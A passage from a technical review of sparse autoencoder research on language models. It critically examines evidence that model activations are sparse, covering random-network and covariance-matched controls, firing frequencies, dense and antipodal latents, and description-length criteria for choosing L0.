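Embeddings are an easy case, though. They form a fixed list with one vector per token (50,257 in GPT-2), so they contain nothing about context, and a rare token counts as much as "the". Deng and colleagues ran a harder test on activations from every layer of the four BERT models, collected by running the models on 800,000 sentences from Wikipedia abstracts. Every layer was sparse by the normalised loss. The embedding layer was the sparsest, the middle layers were less sparse, and the last layers became sparser again. Deng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the middle layers detect many higher-level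 features and the last layers keep only what is needed for the prediction.

### What these results can support

Deng and colleagues lowered λ until the reconstruction explained at least 98% of the variance in every BERT layer, so that figure was chosen in advance and only the sparsity measured at that setting is evidence. They report the layer results without a control at the same settings. They also kept λ fixed across the layers of each model because they lacked computing power. The normalised loss is independent of scale only if λ varies with the size of the weights, so some of the difference between layers could come from differences in the length of the activations.

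A larger problem is that all three controls have equal variance in every direction, whereas language model activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others. For example, if Gaussian data vary in only ten directions, a dictionary of those directions and their opposites can rebuild every point from ten weights. The coefficient norm is then only about 4, because the weights sum to 8.0 on average and the largest averages 1.9. The data would therefore appear very sparse, even though all ten components are present on every input. A Gaussian control with the same variances as the real activations would detect this case. Language models with random weights, which other researchers have used, are an even stricter control.

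Even when the data are sparse sums, the results may not apply to larger models. The biggest BERT model in the experiment has 512 dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) estimate in *Sparse but Wrong* that about 200 latents should be active per token in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. If the latents' strengths were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correct measurement would be about 100, five times the level at which the measures stopped tracking the true value in 256 dimensions.

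The experiments show that activations in small language models are much closer to sparse sums than structureless noise is. They don't reliably count the active features, and they don't show whether the result comes from sparse features or from a few strong components that are always present.

### Firing frequencies in open SAE collections

Most later evidence on larger models is a by-product of training SAEs and consists mainly of firing frequencies, the share of tokens on which each latent is active. These frequencies are easy to misread because their average is L0 divided by the number of latents, and whoever trains the SAE controls both.

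*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) released 256 SAEs covering every layer of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B. Half have 32,768 latents and half have 131,072, and all have an L0 of 50. Regardless of Llama's activations, the latents' average frequency is therefore 0.15% in the smaller SAEs and 0.04% in the larger ones.

During training they watched for latents that fired too rarely or too often. They aimed for about 10% of latents to stay silent over 100,000 tokens, and for fewer than 2% to fire on more than 10% of tokens. The second target is always met at this L0, so it can't be used to detect a problem. With 50 latents active per token, fewer than 500 of the 32,768 latents, or about 1.5%, can each fire on more than 10% of tokens.

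L0 also depends on the method. When He et al. compared TopK SAEs with older ReLU SAEs on the same layers, the ReLU SAEs needed an L0 of about 150 to explain as much variance as the TopK SAEs did with 50. An L0 of 50 with good reconstruction is therefore evidence that a fairly sparse approximation exists, but we can't infer the number of active features from it.

The shape of the distribution of firing frequencies is more informative than its average, because no setting fixes the shape directly. Gao and colleagues found that the logarithm of the firing frequency roughly follows a bell curve, which means that some latents fire far more often than the typical one. If features vary in frequency as latents do, this casts doubt on recovery proofs that assume all features are equally common. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a distribution with several separate peaks rather than one.

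In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) plotted the distribution of latent frequencies for six SAEs on the same layer of Gemma 2 9B, using about 20 million tokens. The SAEs ranged from 16,384 to 524,288 latents, all with an L0 of about 50. Most of the distribution moved towards lower frequencies as the number of latents grew. Some shift was again inevitable, because the average had to fall from 0.31% to 0.01%. The extra latents could be rare features that the smaller SAEs had missed or fragments of common features, and a histogram of frequencies doesn't distinguish the two. A cluster of very frequently active latents remained at every size, which is harder to reconcile with the sparsity assumption.

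Training methods change the distribution of latents' firing frequencies even at the same L0. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) introduced the gradient SAE, which considers each latent's effect on the language model's output when selecting which latents are active. The paper compares it with two other types of SAE, all with 32 active latents per token. The median latent fired on 0.24% of tokens in the gradient SAE, 0.43% in a TopK SAE and 1.10% in an SAE trained to preserve the language model's output. Compared with the other two, the gradient SAE had fewer latents that fired on more than 1% of tokens but more that fired on more than 10%.

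*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the collection to all layers of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The training penalized latents that activate often, so a lack of such latents in this collection would be weak evidence about Gemma 3 itself.

### Variation between tokens and between latents

The number of active latents (L0) can vary widely between tokens, and an average doesn't show this. Lieberum and colleagues measured how SAE performance depends on a token's position in the text, though they tracked reconstruction error rather than the number of active latents. In the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, the error was close to zero on the first few tokens, rose quickly and then gradually levelled off. For the outputs of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens,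 the error was nearly flat after 100 tokens. For the outputs of the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, it peaked around the tenth token.

This pattern would make sense if activations carry more features as context builds up, though the SAEs might also be better at the simple activations at the start of a text. He and colleagues saw a similar but smaller effect with texts of 8,192 tokens, eight times the length used in training. L0 rose from 50 to 55, and the error over the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on the training data. L0 was almost the same for the instruction-tuned version of Llama as for the base model, except at the final layer.

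The active latents on a single token are also unequal. Lieberum and colleagues estimated each latent's effect on the model's score for the correct next token, by multiplying the latent's value by the slope of that score along its direction. They turned the sizes of these effects into shares p that add up to 1, and computed an effective number of active latents:

exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

This equals L0 if all the active latents have the same effect, and 1 if a single latent has all the effect. For effects in the proportions of the earlier example (one of 1, two of 0.5 and twenty of 0.01), it is 4.6, with 23 latents active. In the Gemma SAEs, the effect was spread more widely when more latents were active, especially in the residual stream, and this did not seem to depend on the size of the language model or the number of latents. The measure comes closer to counting how many latents someone must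 look at to explain a prediction. But it uses a local slope, which may not match the effect of removing a latent altogether.

### Choosing L0 by description length

If L0 is a setting, one would like a principle for choosing it. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose the shortest description. Imagine sending activations to a friend who already has the SAE's decoder. For each active latent one has to send its value, which takes B bits, and its position among the D latents, which takes log₂ D bits. The total is at most about

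L0 × (B + log₂ D)

Lowering L0 usually requires a larger dictionary to keep the error the same, so identifying each active latent takes more information. The best L0 lies between the extremes.

With an open SAE on layer 8 of GPT-2 that has 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, describing an activation at 7 bits per value takes 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 numbers of the activation at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens would have an L0 of 1. Ayonrinde and colleagues report that this dictionary would take 13,993 bits, but they appear to have multiplied the 7 bits for the value by the 1,999 bits for the position. Adding them, as their own formula does, gives 2,006 bits, which is still more than the SAE takes but by a much smaller margin.

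The SAE also has an advantage that they acknowledge, since its reconstruction loses 7% of the variance and the alternatives lose none. PCA with the same error would be a fairer dense comparison. At 7 bits per number, 200 principal components would take about as many bits as the SAE, so the SAE gives the shorter description only if PCA needs more than 200 to explain 93% of the variance. The published comparison therefore doesn't show whether sparse codes are shorter than a dense code with the same error.

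Description length and L0 can rank dictionaries differently. Suppose two independent features are each present on 10% of inputs. An SAE can give each feature its own latent, for an L0 of 0.2. It can also add a third latent that replaces the other two on the 1% of inputs that contain both features, which lowers L0 to 0.19. If we only send which latents are on, the two-latent code takes 0.94 bits per input on average and the three-latent code takes 0.95, so the sparser code has the longer description.

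If the two features instead occur together on 9% of inputs, the third latent reduces description length from 0.94 to 0.60 bits, as well as reducing L0. Minimising L0 alone therefore always favours adding the extra latent, even when the combination is too rare for it to reduce description length.

Ayonrinde and colleagues looked for the best L0 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of different sizes, all with the same reconstruction error, and compared their description lengths. The SAE with the shortest description length had latents that resembled pen strokes. Denser SAEs had latents for small fragments of digits, and sparser ones had latents for nearly whole digits. This is encouraging for the idea of choosing L0 by description length, but digits are much simpler than language, and the experiment doesn't give a value of L0 for any language model.

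### Choosing L0 by the length of the activation

Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, try to estimate how strongly features are active from the activation itself. If the feature directions were exactly perpendicular, Pythagoras's theorem would make the squared length of the activation equal to the sum of the squared strengths. For directions that are only nearly perpendicular, they prove that

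‖x‖² / (1 + ε(h − 1)) ≤ ‖a‖² ≤ ‖x‖² / (1 − ε(h − 1))

where a is the list of strengths, h is the number of directions and ε is their mutual coherence.

The guarantee is too weak to be useful for a real SAE. Their GPT-2 SAEs have 12,288 directions in 768 dimensions, and any such set contains a pair with an absolute cosine of at least 0.035. That makes ε(h − 1) at least 429, so the lower limit is less than 1/400 of ‖x‖², and the upper limit no longer applies because its denominator is negative. The estimate may still be reasonable in practice because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. But Lee and colleagues found that the dictionaries of published SAEs often contain pairs of directions that are much more similar than this, and related features that tend to occur together would add overlaps of the same sign.

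The sum of squared strengths also does not determine how many features are active. An activation with a squared length of 2 could contain one feature with strength 1.41, two with strength 1, or two hundred with strength 0.1. The squared length approximates the number of active features only when each of them has strength 1.

Lee and colleagues used the idea to build an SAE that sets the number of active latents separately for each token. It turns on the largest latents until the length of the code matches the length of the activation, and an extra term in the training loss encourages the two lengths to agree. This removes the need to choose k, but the weight of the extra term matters just as much. In tests on layers 6, 7 and 8 of GPT-2, the SAE reconstructed activations better than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs on layers 6 and 8, but only when this weight was 1/32. At other weights it did worse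 than TopK.

### Sparse neurons are a different matter

Other researchers measure how many neurons are active, mainly to reduce the computation needed to run models. In each feed-forward layer, a transformer expands the activation into a longer list of neurons, applies an activation function and maps the result back to the original size. When the function is a ReLU, many neurons are exactly zero, so a computer can skip them.

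Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained language models with ReLU and an L1 penalty on these neurons. A mild penalty kept more than 99% of them inactive on average, with almost no loss of performance. Software that exploits the zeros made billion-parameter models run up to 20.5% faster and train up to 21.9% faster. The number of active neurons again varied widely between tokens, and the highest counts were often orders of magnitude above the average.

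Memory has to be large enough for the densest batch, so *BitSparse* (2026), which concerns compact storage of these neurons, records that batch for each layer as well as the average. It measured activations at 4.2 million token positions for checkpoints of a small GPT-style model in training and at one million for Nemotron-H, a pretrained model.

None of these figures measures the sparsity of features. A single active feature makes every number in an activation non-zero if its direction has no zero entries, so features can be sparse while neurons are dense. Conversely, many features can contribute to the same few active neurons, as happens with polysemantic neurons. The number of zeros also depends on the activation function. Many recent models use smooth functions such as SiLU, which almost never give exactly zero, so counting zeros in these models would find hardly any sparsity, however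 sparse their features are.

A feed-forward layer's output is a weighted sum of one fixed direction per active neuron, so when 99% of its neurons are off, the output is a sparse sum of directions. But most SAEs work on the residual stream, which adds up the outputs of all earlier layers. If a model had 30 layers with 8,000 neurons each, and 80 were active in every layer, the residual stream after the last layer would contain 2,400 contributions from neurons, plus those from attention.

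## Would data without learned sparse features pass the same tests?

An SAE fits a sparse sum of directions to whatever data it receives. A good fit therefore supports the sparsity assumption only if data without sparse features would fit worse. Deng and colleagues made this comparison for small models, but their artificial control data varied equally in every direction, unlike real activations.

Even in data without sparse features, a few dictionary directions can explain most of the variance if the variance is unequal across directions. Suppose Gaussian data has 2,304 dimensions, as in Gemma-2-2B, and the dictionary consists of 2,304 perpendicular directions and their opposites. If only the 80 largest weights are kept for each data point, they explain about 22% of the variance when the data vary equally in all directions, and about 68% when the variance along the i-th direction is proportional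 to 1/i.

### What a control removes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 neuroscience demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper recommends running interpretability methods on randomised networks too, because an effect can be large compared with chance but no larger than in a network that has learned nothing.

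Different controls answer different questions, depending on what they remove.

| Control | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Network with random weights, run on real text | Everything the network learned | The statistics of text and the architecture |
| Trained network, run on random noise | The text | The learned weights |
| Gaussian data with the activations' covariance | Any sparse features | The variance in every direction |
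| SAE with random directions, trained on real activations | The learned dictionary | All the structure of the activations |

A control can also remove too much structure. *PhysSAE* (2026) looks for concepts in networks that solve differential equations. One possible control shuffles a concept's values across points in space and time, but this destroys their smoothness, so every smooth concept passes easily. Untrained networks were a harder test because they also compute many smooth functions.

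### Transformers with random weights

The best-known test of SAEs against randomised language models first appeared in January 2025. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

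- The ordinary trained model.
- A model with all weights replaced by Gaussian noise that has the same mean and variance as each original weight matrix.
- The same, but with the trained token embeddings kept.
- The model as it was before training began.
- The trained model with fresh Gaussian noise in place of each token's embedding, so that even two occurrences of the same word have nothing in common.

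For each SAE, a language model described 100 randomly chosen latents. It then read passages with some tokens marked and judged from the description whether the marks were in the right places. The score is the probability that it rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

In Pythia-6.9B, the results for the trained model and the three randomised versions overlapped, while the version fed noise scored close to 0.5. Explained variance showed a similar pattern. The scores differed more between trained and random models at 70 million parameters, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in their one-layer model. Loss recovered is not useful here, because a random model predicts text badly even when its activations are not replaced.

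The interpretability score was also insensitive to SAE quality. On Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs with two latents per dimension instead of 64, and only four active at a time. Explained variance and loss recovered were clearly worse, but the interpretability scores hardly changed.

### Why random networks can look sparse

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the text is already sparse and random networks preserve this. If an activation is a sparse sum, x = Fa, then multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives

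Wx = (WF)a

The directions change, but the strengths a, and therefore the sparsity, stay the same. They also tried a nonlinear case, compressing three sparse features into two dimensions and passing the result through a small random network with a ReLU. Plotted in the plane, the inputs formed arms along the feature directions. The outputs also formed arms, with even fewer points between them.

Token embeddings are an extreme case of sparse input because a dictionary with one direction per token could reconstruct each embedding with a single active latent. A random transformer adds the outputs of its layers to the embedding without erasing it, so using random weights controls for learning but not for sparsity.

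The other explanation is that random networks create sparsity. To test this, they generated data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, along with Gaussian data with the same mean and standard deviation. They trained SAEs with different L1 penalties on both datasets and on the outputs of a random two-layer network applied to each. At the same explained variance, the codes for the original sparse data were much sparser than those for the Gaussian data. After the random network, the difference was small, which suggests that the outputs look fairly sparse regardless of the input. Word vectors and their Gaussian controls also both became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random network.

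This is weaker evidence than it seems that the network creates sparsity. Random weight matrices stretch some directions and shrink others, so the outputs have unequal variances even if the inputs don't, and this alone allows a better sparse reconstruction. A Gaussian control with the same covariance as the outputs would separate the effect of unequal variances from that of sparsity. Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more in transformers.

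### Single-token latents

What did distinguish trained from random models was how widely a latent's activity spreads over different tokens. Heap and colleagues took the passages that activate a latent most and computed the share p of its total activation that falls on each token in the vocabulary. The entropy of these shares is

−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

It is 0 if the latent responds to a single token, and ln 8 ≈ 2.1 if it responds equally to eight.

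In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise this way. The noise control had high entropy throughout, so high entropy alone doesn't indicate an abstract feature. In Pythia-6.9B, only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

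The published examples illustrate this difference. A latent in layer 20 of one random model responds to "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, but its automatic description misses this obvious pattern and refers to people or entities with authority. Other latents in random models respond to "trainers", "papers" or "tasks". In contrast, a latent in layer 8 of the trained model responds to phrases about economic development.

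Latents that merely detect tokens easily score well, since a description only has to name the token. In the LessWrong discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one reply summarised the reactions of Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers, who accepted the results but thought the automated scoring partly explained them. This explains why the scores overlap, but it also confirms that a high average score can come from such latents.

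Some other methods do distinguish trained models from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for concepts in an activation's individual numbers instead of in SAE latents. Its average detection score was 0.80 for a trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.61 for the same model with random weights, where 0.5 again means guessing. For Mistral 7B, the scores were 0.84 and 0.68. The paper attributes the random models' above-chance scores to similarities between token embeddings, which random weights partly preserve.

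In trained models, too, latents that detect particular tokens can be mistaken for more abstract features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected latents that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. They then inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each latent into text without reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the candidates, depending on the model, layer and dataset. A language model wrote counterexamples for the rest, and no latent passed all the tests.

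Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason why sparse coding might favour such cues. Suppose reasoning always produces a component of strength 1 along one "wait" direction, plus a varied component of total length about 1 spread evenly over 100 other directions. Each of those 100 weights is then typically about 0.1. With perpendicular directions and an L1 penalty of λ = 0.4, sparse coding shrinks every weight by 0.2 and sets those smaller than 0.2 to zero. The cue keeps a weight of 0.8, while the varied component loses about 99% of its squared length. The calculation is idealised and assumes a fixed dictionary, but it shows how a method can discard most of a distributed representation and still return a latent that predicts reasoning.

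### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and made parts of the SAE random instead. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- Frozen decoder: the dictionary consists of random directions that never change, and only the encoder learns.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction may move during training, but its cosine with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
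- Frozen encoder: the encoder's directions are random and fixed, so training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.

They trained these on 500 million tokens of activations from layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. They tested reconstruction, interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. In one causal edit, they replaced some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

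Their headline comparison gives the baselines 0.87 against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs in interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 in sparse probing, 0.73 against 0.72 in causal editing and 0.79 against 0.85 in explained variance. No single baseline achieved all of these. The results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160, show the differences:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Causal editing |
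|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Across the three layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Each SAE had only three training runs, so the remaining comparisons don't show that the SAEs performed equally well. By Chanin's noise estimates, the headline gap in interpretability is too large to be noise, but the gap in probing is not.

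On Llama, the soft-frozen decoder came close to the trained SAE in probing (0.75 against 0.77) and causal editing (0.52 against 0.53), but not in explained variance (0.70 against 0.81). The similar causal editing scores mean little, because one JumpReLU baseline on the same layer, with an explained variance of 0 and probing no better than guessing, still scored 0.49 in causal editing, against 0.53 for the fully trained JumpReLU SAE.

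### What the random baselines can show

A large random dictionary can partly reconstruct any activation, which makes the frozen decoder's reconstruction less surprising. In 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between an activation and a random direction is typically about 0.02. But among 73,728 random directions, the 160 closest to the activation have cosines of about 0.066, and the squares of these add up to 0.69. Adding up the 160 directions, each weighted by its cosine, gives 0.69 times the activation plus an error with a squared length of about 0.69. After rescaling, this sum explains 0.69/1.69 ≈ 41% of the activation.

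Korznikov and colleagues measured an explained variance of 0.43 with uniformly random directions. The calculation doesn't depend on which way the activation points, so it applies equally to data with and without sparse features. An explained variance of 0.43 at this dictionary size and L0 is therefore no evidence of sparse structure, but the trained SAE's 0.85 is far higher.

The soft-frozen decoder comes much closer to the trained SAE, but it is much less random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its directions have almost no chance of coming within a cosine of 0.8 of an arbitrary feature, and conclude that it succeeds through tiny adjustments. But a direction can turn 37 degrees and still have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction. For example, a latent's direction can become 0.8 times its starting direction plus 0.6 times the direction of a feature. Its cosine with that feature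 is then 0.6, about 29 times the typical cosine between random directions. If four such latents are active together, their sum has a cosine of about 0.83 with the feature.

Tighter limits leave the directions less room to learn. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68 and probing with one latent from 0.66 to 0.64. Even at this limit, a latent can reach a cosine of 0.31 with a feature. The soft-frozen results therefore show that good scores don't require accurate directions, but they don't show that the directions learned nothing.

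The frozen encoder is harder to dismiss because the patterns that activate each of its latents come from random directions. About 30% of these latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that some of the tens of thousands of latents will match a labelled concept by chance, which would also explain the probing results.

These experiments and those on random transformers show that good scores on the usual metrics aren't enough to establish that latents match features the model has learned, but they leave open whether its activations have sparse structure. Every frozen baseline used the real activations, so any sparsity in them was present in every comparison. Korznikov and colleagues describe the results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. In their experiment on artificial data, most SAEs missed nearly all the features even though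 the data were sparse sums of them, so an SAE's failure to find features doesn't imply that sparse structure is absent.

### Controls that match the covariance

Korznikov and colleagues strengthened their frozen-decoder baseline by drawing its random directions from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the activations. More of the directions then pointed where the activations vary most, and explained variance rose from 0.43 to 0.57, the figure in the table. The same change lowered the frozen encoder's explained variance from 0.48 to 0.11, so they used uniformly random directions for that baseline.

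Neeraj and Sarkar (2026), in *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?*, found that whether a test works can depend on how its random directions are chosen. They studied a transformer that classifies sprays of particles from simulated collisions. They tested each latent by removing its contribution from the activations and comparing the change in the network's output with the change caused by removing random directions of the same strength. About 5% of ordinary latents should have passed by chance, but 9% to 63% passed when the directions were uniformly random, probably because most such directions miss the part of the activation that affects the output.

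They replaced these directions with ones drawn as

v ∝ Σ^(1/2) g

where Σ is the activations' covariance matrix and g is a vector of independent Gaussian numbers. As a second control they trained SAEs on shuffled activations, in which each of the 128 numbers came from a different, randomly chosen particle. A latent had to have a larger effect than both kinds of control.

Reconstruction again did not distinguish the trained network from its controls. The SAEs explained 94% to 99% of the variance in the trained network, 96% to 99% in an untrained one and 84% to 98% in the shuffled activations. But in the deeper of the two layers tested, 7.5% of the trained network's latents passed the stricter test of their effect on the output, compared with 0.4% for shuffled activations and 0.3% for the untrained network. Latents that tracked known physical quantities were also much more common in the trained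 network. So the latents as a group reflected learning, but no individual latent passed every test after correcting for the number of latents.

One of those tests was whether a latent reappears when one retrains the SAE from a different random start. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that the average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The latents that rarely reappeared contributed little to reconstruction and often responded to fragments of words. But a latent that reappears isn't necessarily a learned feature either. In Neeraj and Sarkar's experiments, up to 32% of latents reappeared for shuffled activations, compared with 1% to 9% for the trained network. Shuffling makes the numbers in an activation independent, so each axis becomes a separate feature that an SAE can find repeatedly.

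On some practical tasks, a learned dictionary clearly beats the controls. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE codes to match symbols between collections such as knowledge graphs or libraries of formal proofs. It compares them with codes from a random dictionary that has about the same average number of active latents, and with whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. Whitening did as well as the SAE or better on two knowledge-graph tasks. On two proof libraries, the SAE beat every control by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the random dictionary matched the SAE only in the average number of active latents, and had just 50 active latents on the median token.

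None of these comparisons trains an SAE on Gaussian data with the same covariance as a language model's activations, so they don't show how much of an explained variance of 0.85 comes from unequal variances alone.

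## Is part of every activation dense rather than sparse?

The additive model describes an activation as a constant, a sparse sum of feature directions and a small error. But some SAE latents are active on a large share of all tokens, and even very large SAEs leave part of the activation unexplained. Both observations could mean that every activation has a dense part, made of components present on every token, though other explanations are possible.

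### Latents that are active much of the time

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. They mainly studied the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with 16,384 latents. Their figures for layer 25, the last layer, imply a little over 100 dense latents, less than 1% of the total. But because each is active on more than 10% of tokens, at least ten of them are active per token on average.

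Gao and colleagues inspected the densest latents in many SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 and kept finding the same ones. One was active on about 40% of tokens and grew stronger later in the text, while another was active on about 35% and was stronger earlier. A third peaked at the first token, and a fourth responded to repetitive text such as lists of dates.

The number of dense latents also depends on the SAE's settings. When Gao and colleagues allowed 512 latents to be active at once on GPT-2's 768-dimensional activations, the SAEs learned many dense latents and behaved more like PCA. A dense latent therefore doesn't prove that the network has a dense feature.

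### Why sparsity penalties handle dense features badly

Suppose activations have an average squared length of 1, and all feature directions are perpendicular. Half of the squared length comes from 20 active sparse features, out of thousands, each with a squared strength of 0.025. The other half comes from 100 dense features, whose strengths across tokens follow a bell curve centered on zero, with an average square of 0.005. Even with a perfect dictionary, a TopK SAE with k = 20 would explain only about 52% of the variance. It would use most of its active latents for the sparse features, because few dense features are as strong on any given token.

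A penalty on the number of active latents has a similar effect. If each active latent adds λ to the loss, activating one lowers the total loss only when it reduces the squared error by more than λ. Dense features can together account for much of the variance even if each would reduce the error by less than λ on most tokens.

Sparsity also doesn't determine the direction of a dense feature. If two features are always active, a rotated pair of directions needs no more latents than the true pair. As expected, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a 2025 workshop paper, found that SAEs trained from different random starts learned different dense latents that spanned the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues found more generally that latents that don't reappear in another run often lie in subspaces that do.

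### Opposite pairs

Most dense latents have a partner that points the other way. Sun and colleagues measure this with an antipodality score. For latent i, with encoder direction eᵢ and decoder direction dᵢ, it is

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) · cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

A latent scores close to 1 when another latent's encoder and decoder directions are nearly opposite to its own. Two nearly identical latents would also score this high, but Sun and colleagues found no such pairs. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. This held for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and for both GPT-2 and Gemma.

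A dense feature that varies in both directions around its mean would produce such pairs of opposite latents, because latents can't be negative. A single latent could represent the feature if the encoder added a large constant, say three standard deviations, and the decoder bias subtracted it again. Alternatively, two opposite latents could each represent one side. The pair incurs a smaller L1 penalty, since its values sum to 0.8 standard deviations on average instead of 3. It also incurs a smaller penalty on the number of active latents, because both can be off when the feature is near its mean. If both are off within half a standard deviation of the mean, each is active on 31% of tokens and the pair loses only 3% of the feature's variance.

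The workshop paper found that opposite latents are never active on the same token. This favours the idea that each pair represents the two halves of one line, at least in the SAEs it examined. Gao and colleagues had noticed opposite pairs in GPT-2 and suspected a training failure, in which the second latent cancels false activations of the first, but one latent can cancel another only when both are active.

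### Removing the dense directions and retraining

Sun and colleagues tested whether training creates dense latents regardless of the data. They trained TopK SAEs on layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, using a billion tokens, then removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations and trained new SAEs on what was left. As a control, they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents instead. The new SAEs had far fewer dense latents than the originals or the controls, both for SAEs with 16,384 latents and for those with 32,768. The number of dense latents also stabilized early in training.

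So dense latents come from particular directions in the activations, but those directions may not be dense features themselves. The control matched the number of latents but probably removed much less variance. Many sparse features could also overlap with the same direction, so that some of them contribute to it on most tokens. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some dense latents may be noisy mixtures of sparse features.

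The distinction matters for SAE design because developers have tried to eliminate dense latents with a penalty, as in Gemma Scope 2. A reader commenting on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a 2025 post about one such penalty, objected that these latents might be axes of a dense subspace. If so, splitting them into latents that activate less often could improve interpretability scores while making the dictionary a worse match for the network's own features.

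### What dense latents track

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma-2-2B into six types with automatic tests.

| Type | Test | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation above 0.4 (in absolute value) with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text | Sentence and paragraph position before layer 10, position in the text at all depths |
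| Context binding | Steering changes the topic of the generated text in the expected direction in over 75% of the cases where it changes | Middle layers |
| Output entropy | Over 20% of the encoder direction lies in the ten directions with the least effect on token scores | Last layers |
| First letter | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it promotes or suppresses most begin with the same character | Final layer |
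| Part of speech | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts its activity, with a score above 0.75 (0.5 is guessing) | Early layers |
| Principal component | Cosine above 0.75 with the first principal component | Throughout the model |

From the start, position and part of speech seemed the least likely properties to be sparse, since every token has them. The latents for the next token's first letter are closer to the 10% limit. The one for R is active on 16% of tokens, and only 21 of the 114 first-letter latents in layer 25 are dense.

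The context-binding latents seem to change meaning from text to text. One opposite pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues had the model continue a text while they pushed its activations towards one latent or the other, and a second language model judged which latent's examples the continuation resembled. The judge found only 2% to 5% of cases unclear for the most successful pairs when the examples came from the same text, but 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. These latents may mark which of several current topics is active without giving any topic a fixed direction, although they could also represent some general property that is hard to describe.

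The causal evidence is stronger for the entropy latents, where entropy means the uncertainty of the model's next-token prediction. When Sun and colleagues removed the information along some of these directions, entropy changed much more than when they did the same for randomly chosen latents. The effect shrank when they froze the step that rescales the activation before the output. A component in these directions barely affects the token scores directly, but it makes the activation longer, so rescaling shrinks the other components and makes the prediction less certain.

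An earlier workshop paper, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, linked dense latents to the principal directions of variance. In the larger study, only one pair usually aligned with the first principal component, and most dense latents did not lie mainly in the top five components. Some dense features seem real, but the six types cover less than half of all dense latents, and the rest could still be mixtures or products of training.

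### High variance does not mean high density

A few tokens with huge activations can produce most of the variance. In many models, the first token of a text has an activation more than ten times as long as the others, and later tokens attend to it when nothing else is relevant. If one token in 128 has a component 30 times as long as a typical activation, always in the same direction, that direction accounts for about 87% of the variance even though it is inactive on 99% of tokens.

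Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the share of variance explained by the first principal component in the middle layers of ten models. The share ranged from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. When they excluded the first position, it fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but was still 99.7% in Qwen.

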